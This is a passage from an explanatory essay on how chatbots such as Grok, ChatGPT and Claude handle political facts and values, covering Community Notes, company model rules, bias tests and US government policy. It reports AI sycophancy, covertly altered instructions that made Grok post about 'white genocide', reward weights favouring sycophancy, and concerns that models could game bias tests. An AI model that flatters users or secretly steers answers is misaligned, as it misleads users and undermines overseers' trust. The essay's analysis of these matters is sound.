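| 0 (opinion or unverifiable) | 51% | 58% | 0% |
| +1 (largely plausible) | 100% | 95% | 0% |

Claude never kept the charitable role when it judged a statement to be distorted, even with instructions to look for a valid core in statements that the fact-check contradicted. Gemini had the opposite problem and stopped criticising statements it considered plausible. (Its figure for a score of 0 comes from only two explanations.)

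This is partly good news, since a model that defends any falsehood on request would be a poor guide to the truth. But the same model gave both the factual score and the explanation, so its hostility to a statement may have caused the low score rather than resulted from it. Claude also kept the charitable role in only 18 per cent of its assessments of ideologically charged English statements, compared with about half for the other two categories. The ideologically charged statements are largely about values, so a charitable reading of them needn't defend anything false. Someone who used such a system to assess whether racial preferences are fair might hear from two critics while believing that one of them was a defender.

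One model's mistake in the fact-check can also affect every role. When Dietrich replaced Gemini's fact-checks of the German statements with Perplexity's, which listed nearly twice as many contradictions, the share of assessments in which Claude kept the charitable role fell from 48 to 33 per cent. Mistral's share barely changed. The study is small and has one author, and its comparison of Claude and Mistral is weak because Mistral classified its own explanations. Even so, assigning three roles clearly doesn't guarantee three points of view.

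### Comparing chatbots and switching

A user can get a more independent second opinion by asking another company's chatbot. Wack and Warren gave a model from Perplexity 600 requests that Grok had already answered. Among those it could resolve, it agreed with 84.2 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 per cent of its "false" ones. It judged 100 of the 167 posts with mixed Grok verdicts to be accurate. If one chatbot calls a post true and the other calls it false, at least one is wrong, so the user knows to check the claim. But the chatbots may also agree because both relied on the same bad page.

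People can also abandon a chatbot they disagree with. The developer may notice them leaving, but can't tell from that alone which answer they objected to or whether it was wrong. Users already divide by party to some extent. On X, Grok's users lean Republican and Perplexity's lean Democratic. If everyone moved to a chatbot that shared their politics, few people would ever see an answer that contradicted them. A single sycophantic chatbot has the same effect, because it tends to agree with whoever is using it.

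However, switching chatbots leaves more evidence than sycophancy does. If two chatbots disagree but each gives every user the same answer, a journalist can easily compare them, while a sycophantic chatbot's two answers are in separate private conversations.

### Public answers that few people see

Grok's replies on X are public, so in principle anyone can spot a mistake in them. For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 requests and replies from March to May 2025, soon after Grok arrived on the site. The median reply appeared on screens 44 times and received no likes, reposts or replies. Most requests were deep in existing conversations, where casual readers rarely look.

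Asking Grok about a post also didn't seem to alert the people who write corrections. Only 4.9 per cent of the 69,157 posts that users asked about received any Community Note, and posts with more requests to Grok were no more likely to get a helpful one. Grok replied a median of 2.68 minutes after a request, while the first helpful note came a median of 21 hours after the post. On 85.7 per cent of the posts that eventually got a helpful note, somebody had already asked Grok. People therefore had Grok's answer well before a helpful note appeared, and hardly anyone else was in a position to correct that answer.

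### How Community Notes picks a correction

A successful Community Note reaches a much larger audience because X displays it under the post. Contributors write notes and rate one another's as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). According to X, a note appears if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it as helpful.

X's software applies this rule by trying to predict every rating. For rater $u$ and note $n$, the predicted rating is

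$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The average, $\mu$, reflects how favourably people rate notes in general. The rater term, $i_u$, is high for someone who finds most notes helpful. $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale that in practice runs roughly from left to right. Their product, the viewpoint match, raises the prediction when the rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note term, $i_n$, is the part of the note's appeal that remains after accounting for generous raters and political agreement.

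The software sets all these numbers together so that its predictions match the real ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on the note term as on the viewpoint numbers, so when either could explain a good rating, the software mostly attributes it to political agreement.

*Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that, to count as helpful, a note currently needs a note term of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint number between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also pass other checks, such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) explains that notes with a term of −0.08 or less count as not helpful. Notes in between need more ratings.

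Suppose a post misstates Black enrolment at Harvard and three people write notes correcting it. To keep the example simple, assume the average is 0.20, every rater term is 0, and each rater is at either −1 (left) or +1 (right). Each note has many ratings, split evenly between left and right unless only one side has rated it.

| | Average rating from the left | Average rating from the right | Note term | Size of viewpoint number | Displayed? |
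|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | No |
| Note B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.10 | Yes, if it passes the other checks |
| Note C | 1.0 | No ratings | 0.13 | 0.67 | No |

For Note B, the viewpoint match adds 0.1 to the left's ratings and subtracts 0.1 from the right's, so it cancels out in the average. The average rating is 0.8, and subtracting 0.20 leaves a note term of 0.60. The same calculation gives Note A only 0.30. For Note C, the note term and the viewpoint match must add up to 0.80. The unequal penalty gives the note term one sixth of that, about 0.13, however many people on the left rate the note as helpful.

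The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it works like adding about nine ratings of zero to every note. If $k$ is the number of real ratings and $\bar{r}$ is the average amount left after subtracting everything except the note term, then

$$i_n = \bar{r} \times \frac{k}{k + 8.97}$$

Note B has an $\bar{r}$ of 0.60. With 10 ratings its note term would be only 0.32, and it would need 18 ratings to reach 0.40. Many notes never receive enough ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 waiting notes that met all the main model's other requirements and found that a third would qualify if they received more ratings like those they already had. Among those at least 180 days old, 44.3 per cent had received no ratings from established raters after their first day. Since late 2025, X has also used a second model that allows notes to be displayed with fewer ratings.

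Laprevotte proposes displaying a note once its ratings are stronger in every respect than those of several notes X has already displayed. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule added 35,945 displayed notes, and a representative group of raters judged them about as helpful as the notes that only X's system displayed.

### When raters disagree about a fact

Like maximum equal approval, the Community Notes rule does not measure whether a statement is true. Displayed notes are still often accurate, and Laprevotte cites research in which medical professionals judged 98 per cent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. But if one side rejects a fact, its ratings can keep an accurate note from appearing on the site.

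This seems to have happened after the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026. Posts on X claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late update. But the Associated Press's automatic feed had updated one group of candidates 60 seconds before the group that included Pratt, who received 21,870 votes across the two updates. County records showed this, and the Trump administration's federal prosecutor in Los Angeles called the claim false. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim and had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes debunked the claim, but X displayed none of them.

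More ratings probably wouldn't have helped, because an outside tracking tool classified nearly all the notes as having plenty of ratings but no consensus. DiResta blames partisan raters who wanted to believe the claim. The published notes don't prove anyone's motives, but the result shows the limits of judging corrections only by whether people who usually disagree can accept them.

Agreement can also collapse after X displays a note. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) found that 30.2 per cent of the 43,782 displayed notes it studied from November 2022 to mid-2024 later disappeared. Once a note became visible, raters who usually agreed with its writer became more favourable to it, while those who usually disagreed became more hostile. Notes on political and health posts were especially likely to disappear. Early readers of a post might therefore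 have seen a correction that later readers did not.

### A field test of AI-written notes

X also lets people submit notes written by AI, which contributors rate in the same way. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, used this to see how both sides respond to an AI's corrections outside a laboratory. From November 2025 to January 2026, their system used Grok to search for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether a post needed a note and, if so, to write one. It produced 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. The researchers compared these with 1,332 notes people had written on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters.

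| Raters | AI notes, average share rated helpful | Human notes, average share rated helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right | 73.1% | 67.5% |

AI notes did better with all three groups, although their advantage was smallest on the right. X labels these notes as AI-written, so the advantage didn't come from raters mistaking them for human-written ones. The difference was modest when the same person rated both kinds of note on a post. Raters gave the two notes the same rating 71 per cent of the time and preferred the AI note in 54.4 per cent of the remaining comparisons.

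X nevertheless displayed only 13.1 per cent of the AI notes, compared with 18 per cent of the human ones. AI writers can work on a post only after enough users have flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and collected a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, X displayed about 28 per cent of the AI notes and 27 per cent of the human ones. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average note term (0.21 compared with 0.18), but the difference in how many qualified for display could have been due to chance.

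R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) gives a comparison more favourable to AI. From September 2025 to March 2026, 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4 per cent of the total, and X displayed 18 per cent of them, more than double the rate for human notes. However, AI writers work only on posts that users have flagged, while people can also write notes on obscure posts that few raters see. The human notes in Li and Bakker's test were on flagged posts too, and X displayed them at about twice the usual rate. The choice of posts may therefore explain much of the gap R Street found.

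The field test shows that an AI can write corrections that people on both sides find helpful. The raters weren't checking the corrections against an answer key, so their ratings don't establish that the corrections were accurate.

### Doubted posts that get no public verdict

Most posts that people doubt never receive a public correction or confirmation. Wack and Warren examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about in January and February 2026. Contributors had written no note on 84.4 per cent of them, and only 3.3 per cent displayed a note when the researchers checked months later.

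Contributors can also write a note confirming that a post is not misleading, but X's software shows it only to other raters and never to ordinary readers, however well it is rated. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the doubted posts, and raters marked them helpful more often than notes calling a post misleading (60.6 per cent of ratings compared with 50 per cent). A person who wrongly doubts Harvard's enrolment figures could therefore get confirmation from Grok but not from a Community Note.

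The lack of a note therefore says very little about whether a post is true. Of the posts that Grok judged true (51.4 per cent of those with a clear verdict), 1.6 per cent had a displayed note, compared with 7 per cent of the ones it judged false. If Grok's verdicts were all correct, the probability that a post without a note is true would be

$$\frac{0.514 \times 0.984}{0.514 \times 0.984 + 0.486 \times 0.930} \approx 0.53$$

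A reader who sees no note should therefore raise their confidence in the post only from about 51 to 53 per cent. This is a rough estimate, because Grok makes mistakes and some notes correct a post's framing without disputing its main claim.

According to Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk*, the share of Community Notes that X displayed fell from 13.1 per cent in March 2024 to 8.2 per cent in May 2025. Contributors are slightly more likely to write again if X displays their first note, so a low display rate may also discourage future corrections.

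### One trusted source or many

If people on both sides of a dispute trusted the same chatbot, they could argue from the same facts. But they would also share its mistakes, and the more they trusted it, the less reason they would have to check its answers. Some people might therefore prefer several competing chatbots, even if each was a little less accurate.

Suppose that one trusted chatbot is right on 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions. On the other five, all its users get the same wrong answer. Now suppose that the public is divided equally among three chatbots, each right on 90 questions, and that their mistakes are independent. The average user gets twice as many wrong answers, but the chatbots disagree on about 27 of the 100 questions:

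$$1 - 0.9^3 - 0.1^3 = 0.27$$

All three chatbots are wrong together on only one question in a thousand, so users who compared answers would know where to look for mistakes. To end up with fewer mistakes than the single chatbot's users, they would have to correct just over half of the wrong answers that the disagreements exposed.

People who choose a chatbot for its politics are unlikely to consult its rivals, and they may not believe them if they do. If users don't compare answers, having several chatbots just means more wrong answers. Chatbots also learn from much of the same text, so they are likely to share some mistakes. For questions with an official record, such as registration deadlines, one accurate and widely trusted source would probably be better than several partisan ones.

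A large audience can also help people find mistakes. If one in 10,000 users checks an answer and reports an error, a chatbot with 100,000 users asking the same question will get 10 reports. If a single chatbot had 300,000 such users, and their trust in it halved the rate of checking, it would still get 15. The worry that people won't check a trusted source is justified only if trust reduces the rate of checking by a larger factor than the audience grows. But the reports are useful only if users get the same answer and the developer or the public sees the reports. A sycophantic chatbot with 300,000 users might get no reports, because it would tell each user what they already believed.

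Checkers also need evidence that doesn't come from the chatbot. Grok supplied the research for Li and Bakker's AI notes, and 2.6 per cent of the human notes in their comparison cited Grok. After the Los Angeles primary, some contributors wrote notes defending the false claim, saying Grok had confirmed it. Grok had at first described the result as anomalous, with a caveat that the data might be incomplete, and it rejected the claim only after corrections appeared online. X's AI tool for drafting notes made a related mistake when it confirmed that the screenshot was real but didn't check the claim about the votes. If contributors and fact-checkers all consult the same chatbot, their agreement with it is no longer an independent check, however many of them agree.

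Official records eventually exposed the mistake about Pratt's votes. No such record can be used to check a chatbot's answer about whether racial preferences are fair, so the main evidence that the answer rests on a disputed assumption comes from people who disagree with it. If everyone accepted one chatbot's view that only individuals can have moral claims, few people would hear the case for group redress.

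## How companies, expert panels and the public set the standard

Developers can reduce that risk by training chatbots to describe both views of group redress without endorsing either, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do. But each company's own staff write the rules and decide which questions to treat as open.

### What companies tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, distinguishes factual questions from moral ones. If someone asks whether the Earth is flat, the model should give the answer with the strongest evidence. If someone asks whether euthanasia should be legal, it should describe the laws, norms and arguments without taking a side. The exception is a grave violation of human rights, such as genocide or slavery, which the model should plainly call wrong.

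Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (13 November 2025) sets out similar aims, and the company's January 2026 constitution for Claude keeps much the same defaults.

| | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| When to state a conclusion | On factual questions, and where there is no valid opposing view | Accuracy on every topic |
| When to give several views | On moral questions and other topics with multiple perspectives | Where there is no empirical or moral consensus |
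| When to withhold an opinion | On most moral questions | On political questions, unless the user asks, and often even then |
| Whether to argue one side on request | Generally yes | Yes, for most viewpoints |

Anthropic and OpenAI draw the line between open and settled questions differently. Anthropic's wording is close to the disagreement test that Hand rejected, since a large group can break a consensus just by disagreeing. OpenAI's wording is closer to the epistemic test, because someone has to judge whether an opposing view is valid. Asked about Hand's example, the morality of homosexual acts, a model that followed Anthropic's wording literally would present several views, while one that followed OpenAI's might not.

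OpenAI also wants a model to give each view attention in proportion to both how widely it is accepted and how strong its evidence is. The more popular view can have weaker evidence, as it does on rent control, and OpenAI gives no rule for how much space that view should get.

In one of OpenAI's worked examples, a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action. The model may decline to give an opinion and offer to present different perspectives, or it may summarise both sides straight away. In OpenAI's sample summary, supporters say the policy makes up for historical inequalities and critics call it discrimination. The summary doesn't mention enrolment or wages. That omission is reasonable when the user has asked what the model believes, but the summary would be a poor answer for someone who wanted to know what the policy does.

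Anthropic has also published some of the character traits it rewards Claude for showing. One is answering in a way that nobody could identify as conservative or liberal, which can conflict with accuracy when the evidence favours one side. Another is presenting objective data without suggesting that users need to change their minds, although good data sometimes gives them a reason to. Anthropic describes the traits as experimental and often revises them.

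The other large developers have taken different approaches. In 2024, Google had Gemini decline questions about elections and refer people to its search engine. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that it wanted the model to be able to explain both sides of a contentious issue, and that refusals on debated topics had fallen from 7 per cent to below 2 per cent. xAI publishes some of the system instructions it gives its model, Grok. In July 2025, it instructed Grok to look for sources representing all parties, to assume that subjective views in the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The assumption about the media is itself a position on a contested question, how far people should trust the press.

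All these rules are defaults. In another of OpenAI's examples, a business has told the model behind its app to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. The model should then argue against the policy, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know why. Anthropic likewise lets businesses that use its developer interface give Claude their own values. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) repeats a promise never to use hidden instructions to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT itself. A test of ChatGPT or Claude therefore doesn't show how an app built on the same model will answer.

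### Who can change the rules

Dozens of OpenAI employees have written parts of the *Model Spec*. Any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes itself as the "final authority" on what the company wants Claude to be, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic doesn't specify who must approve changes.

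A single changed instruction can alter a model's answers, even when the model has learned nothing new about the subject. On 14 May 2025, Grok began replying to unrelated posts on X with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa, the claim that there is a campaign to wipe out the country's white farmers. xAI said that somebody had altered Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic. Users noticed within hours because the replies were public and had nothing to do with the posts. They would have found it much harder to spot an instruction that slanted only answers to questions about South Africa, especially in private conversations.

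After this episode, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions, so outsiders can look for changes of that kind, but they can't see changes made through training. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes how, in July 2025, a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Elon Musk, who owns xAI, called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day, a new version named low birth rates instead. A New York Times analysis found that Grok's answers to more than half of a set of political questions moved to the right between the May and July versions. Brookings thinks further training most likely explains the shift.

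The July change is in some ways more worrying than the one in May. xAI could describe the "white genocide" instruction as a breach of its own rules, but in July the owner used his authority to change the answer about civilisation. No record can show which threat to civilisation is biggest, so nobody could prove the old or the new answer wrong.

### One constitution, many political leanings

A developer can also change a model's politics without changing its published principles. For *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Claude's constitution into a list of 329 behaviours that another model could score separately. They used two scores for political balance, one for how fully an answer developed liberal arguments and one for conservative arguments. The reward for an answer $y$ was a weighted sum of its scores:

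$$R(y) = \sum_k w_k s_k(y)$$

Here $s_k$ is the score for behaviour $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Suppose two answers are equally good except that the first scores 3 for liberal argument and 2 for conservative argument, while the second scores 2 and 3. If both weights are 1, these scores add 5 to each answer's reward. If the liberal weight falls to 0.9 and the conservative weight rises to 1.1, the scores add 4.9 to the first answer's reward and 5.1 to the second's. The second answer now has the higher reward, and so will the more conservative answer in every other case where the rewards would otherwise be close.

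Gaebler and colleagues trained three fairly small open models on the highest-scoring answers, and repeated the process with different weights. As they put more weight on conservative argument, the models' answers moved to the right, even on political topics left out of the training. Across the different weights, the models' leanings covered about as wide a range as those of existing models from many developers.

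The same experiment showed that a written rule can fail to produce the incentive it describes. The researchers had each model rank answers with the constitution as a guide, then worked out the weights implied by its rankings. The weights for Gemma, one of Google's open models, rewarded sycophancy, which the constitution discourages. The researchers could see and reverse the mistake because sycophancy had its own weight.

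Anthropic doesn't train Claude this way, so the results don't reveal what Claude's training rewards. They show that outsiders would learn more from a company's weights than from its principles. But as Gaebler and colleagues acknowledge, seeing the weights wouldn't settle whose values should determine them.

### How companies test for bias

Anthropic tests for bias by asking a model for the same kind of help from two opposing political positions. One prompt might ask for an essay supporting a Democratic health policy, and the other for an essay supporting a Republican one. The November 2025 test used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers for even-handedness, and a pair scored low if, for instance, one side received three detailed paragraphs and the other only bullet points.

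Of the six models tested, all now out of date, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. Llama 4 also had the highest refusal rate, at 9 per cent. Meta had reported a rate of under 2 per cent a few months earlier, but the two tests used different questions, so both figures could be right.

The differences between the leading models are hard to interpret because Anthropic tested them under different conditions. It gave its own models their system instructions, to which it had recently added a request for even-handedness, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make a noticeable difference. Gemini still came first, but GPT-5 might have done better with the instructions it has in ChatGPT.

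Using Claude as the grader is another weakness. Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that companies shouldn't mark their own work, because a biased model may not recognise its own bias and the public won't trust the result. Anthropic checked for this by having GPT-5 grade some of the same answers. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent among people doing a similar task. But two models can agree because they share a bias, and Hall, Westwood and Grimmer found that models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. The graders also disagreed about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

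More fundamentally, the grader checks whether each side gets evidence of similar strength. If a user requests one essay arguing that California's ban lowered Hispanic applicants' wages and another arguing that it raised them, an accurate model would give much better evidence in the first and could lose marks for doing so.

OpenAI published its own test for political bias in October 2025. One of its models graded answers to about 500 prompts for five kinds of bias, including one-sided coverage, political opinions that the chatbot presented as its own, and language that inflamed the user's feelings. The company reported that its GPT-5 models showed 30 per cent less bias than their predecessors, and that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers showed any sign of political bias.

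The second figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics. If one answer in 200 were political, 0.01 per cent of all answers would be 2 per cent of the political ones. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* also argues that OpenAI never defines bias and mostly measures how the model behaves in conversation. A model could avoid opinions and inflammatory language and still get the facts wrong.

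Brookings criticises both companies for a lack of transparency, because outsiders can't tell how they developed the tests or whether a model could be trained to game them. The criticism applies more to OpenAI, which gave little detail about its prompts and no way to reproduce the results. Anthropic released its prompts and grading instructions, which makes its test easier to check but also easier for a developer to train for.

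### What outside testers found

In a June 2026 test by the Washington Post, ChatGPT's model gave mostly left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave both sides in more than 90 per cent of its answers. Vivek (2026), in *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*, reports that Grok, Claude, DeepSeek and Arya, a chatbot from the conservative social network Gab, also handled political questions very differently from one another.

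ChatGPT's result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule that a model should present opposing views fairly by default. OpenAI doesn't claim that its models always follow its rules, and it admits that training can teach a model things the company didn't intend. It writes the rules to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead, but balance on political topics had been a published aim for much longer than that.

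However, neither of the Post's figures measures accuracy, and some of Gemini's two-sided answers may have been false balance. The gap may also matter less to readers than it seems to, since the default answers of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash got similar approval scores in the PARETO study.

In late 2025, Brookings researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes to test how they respond when someone demands an opinion, and repeated the demand up to five times if a chatbot refused. Gemini consistently refused, on the grounds that an AI has no political beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused too, although it had refused only 3 per cent of the prompts in Anthropic's test. The results are compatible because Anthropic mostly asked for essays, stories and analysis, and the company wants Claude to withhold political opinions.

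ChatGPT eventually answered, and its answers leaned left. In OpenAI's sample reply to a user who insists that the model pick a side, the model flips an imaginary coin. Real coin flips would have put ChatGPT near the middle of the scale, so its answers must have reflected something else. Brookings found no evidence that the mainstream chatbots, other than Grok, had moved to the right since Donald Trump returned to office.

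### Panels of experts

Company staff know how to build models but may know little about Iran or immigration law, and they have commercial reasons to avoid certain answers. In *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics*, Hall (2026) therefore argues for independent panels with experts from both parties. Hall advises Forum AI, the company behind one of the tests of chatbots' election answers. Forum AI recruits people from intelligence, journalism, universities and foreign policy to judge difficult answers, then trains models to imitate their judgements so it can grade far more answers than the experts could read.

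Experts can notice faults that ordinary raters would miss. When Forum AI asked ChatGPT why the United States and Israel had bombed Iran, the answer relied entirely on one broadcaster, Al Jazeera. A reader who knew little about the conflict might have found the answer fair. An expert could tell what other reporting would have added, and panel members from opposing parties could challenge one another's assumptions before agreeing on a mark.

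But somebody has to choose the experts, and a panel drawn from two parties can miss errors that both parties share. Hall himself had warned in *AI's Political Architecture* against an expert-driven "monoculture" around what counts as truth. He wanted companies to make decisions such as when a model stays neutral and when it states a conclusion, and outside organisations to check how clearly the companies explain them. A panel that marks answers right or wrong goes further. It could reduce the danger of a monoculture by publishing its members' disagreements, which a grading model trained to give a single mark would otherwise hide.

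Expertise also helps much less with values than with facts. A former intelligence officer may know better than most people why a government ordered an attack, but has no special authority on whether groups can have moral claims.

### Rules written with public input

Ordinary people have as good a claim as experts to decide how a chatbot should handle questions of value. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project ran an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The organisers kept the rules that had support from different opinion groups and trained a small model on them. About half of the public's rules overlapped with Anthropic's own. The resulting model showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes than one trained on Anthropic's rules, but had much the same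 political leanings.

OpenAI later used public input to revise rules it was already applying. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts and explained their choices. A model then ranked the same answers according to the *Model Spec*, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The rankings differed most on political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list improvements based on this input among the changes made on 12 September 2025.

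This process can reveal where a company's rules differ from what people want, and it gives the public some influence but no power to decide. OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the answers. Its staff and models turned people's rankings into proposed rules, and internal reviewers accepted some and rejected others. The reviewers had reasons for overruling participants, such as the risk that a looser rule would help someone run mass political persuasion, which a person comparing four answers has no reason to consider. But OpenAI never asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views, and it acknowledges that so much automation may make the process less legitimate.

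Even with a larger survey, the company would still decide what to do with the results. It could instead promise in advance to adopt any rule that won enough support on both sides, within limits set by law and safety, but someone would still have to choose which public to ask. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, and a panel of Americans alone might have wanted different rules on political content. Votes also can't settle the factual parts of a mixed question.

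### Openly partisan models

If no single standard can satisfy everyone, companies could offer models with different politics and let people choose. American newspapers once worked this way. Hall cites research by the economists Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin showing that in 1870 almost 90 per cent of urban dailies that covered politics advertised their link to a party. As printing became cheaper and journalism more professional, newspapers also began to compete on neutral facts, so an openly partisan market can become less partisan.

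Openly labelling a model's lean lets readers allow for it, which they can't do with a model that claims to be neutral but isn't. Having a variety of models also limits the damage one owner can do, because an instruction like the one that changed Grok's answers in May 2025 affects only that owner's users.

But the label has to be accurate, and Brookings found that it sometimes isn't. Truth Search, the chatbot on Donald Trump's social network Truth Social, drew on only a handful of conservative outlets but came out on the left in both quizzes. It uses Perplexity's technology and seemed to differ from Perplexity mainly in the sources it cited, some of which had little to do with the question. A conservative who trusted the label would get left-leaning answers with links to conservative outlets. Grok moved to the right on one quiz but still came out as an "establishment liberal" on the other.

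Arya's answers did match its label. It scored at the conservative end of both quizzes and rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. It also gave different answers on repeated attempts to 42.5 per cent of the questions, and it sometimes scrambled the words of the answer it had chosen. A small company may be able to give a model a political identity without being able to make it reliable.

Competition rewards the answers that customers want, which may not be the most accurate. In the experiment by He, Horne and Nevo, most liberals and most conservatives chose the fact-checking chatbot aligned with their own politics. A partisan model might gain as many users by leaving out a finding that its own side dislikes as by being right about something the other side denies.

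## How governments try to set the standard

A government can demand accuracy even when customers don't reward it, by refusing to buy inaccurate models or punishing the companies that sell them. But officials then have to decide which answers are accurate, and they have political interests. The US government has set conditions for the models it buys and has proposed a standard for all AI companies. China already has content rules for chatbots that serve its public.

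### Conditions for selling to the US government

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (White House, 2025), an executive order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful when a user wants facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars a model from manipulating its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

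The White House counts suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex as DEI, along with the ideas of critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism. Its examples of bad output include pictures that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings, and a chatbot's advice not to "misgender" anyone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

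The pictures were factually wrong, while the advice was a moral judgement that hardly anyone would share. Unconscious bias is partly a factual matter, since psychologists can test for it. If an official asks whether it affects university admissions, the first principle requires the model to report the evidence, whichever side it helps. The second principle forbids only manipulated answers, so an honest summary of the evidence should comply. But a company may prefer its model to avoid the subject, because an agency that cancels a contract for non-compliance can charge the company for removing the model.

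In December 2025, the White House budget director issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), which gives agencies guidance on applying the order. Companies that want federal contracts must measure their models' political bias and disclose the results, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies (Crowell & Moring, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*).

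Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting companies evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Self-evaluation matters because the same model can pass an affinity test and fail a turnabout test, which would give its developer a reason to report only the first.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, has also written an AI clause for new contracts. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of a draft, including its "unbiased AI principles" (Will, August 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause, which includes some changes industry groups requested, took effect on 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The GSA didn't wait for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new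 contracts*). The Pentagon has also issued guidance on the two principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*), although the 2025 order allows exceptions for national security systems.

### How hidden steering could count as deception

On the same day as Vought's guidance, Trump signed a second order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 90 days to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The FTC released its proposal on 1 July 2026, nearly four months late. The official version is *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

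The legal basis is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company said, omitted or did something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer on a point that matters to their decisions. Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out how the agency applies this test to AI.

The FTC says that AI companies have told the public, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim to produce the best output that technology and resources allow. It cites advertising phrases such as "truth-seeking AI companion", which xAI uses for Grok. It argues that consumers therefore reasonably expect truthful answers and have no reason to expect a hidden ideological aim, so a company that secretly steers its model towards such an aim may be deceiving them.

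Suppose a company advertises its chatbot as accurate but, because its managers support California's ban on affirmative action, trains it never to mention that Hispanic applicants' wages fell after the ban. Under the FTC's theory, this could be deception whatever the company's motive, so complying with a state law would be no defense. The theory wouldn't apply if the chatbot omitted the finding only because its web search missed the study. As Inside Privacy (2026) explains, the FTC distinguishes deliberate steering from mistakes caused by technical limits.

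The company could avoid liability by disclosing what it was doing. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the disclosure must be more prominent and persistent the further the model departs from what consumers expect. A sentence in the terms of service would not be enough, nor would a single notice that later advertising contradicted.

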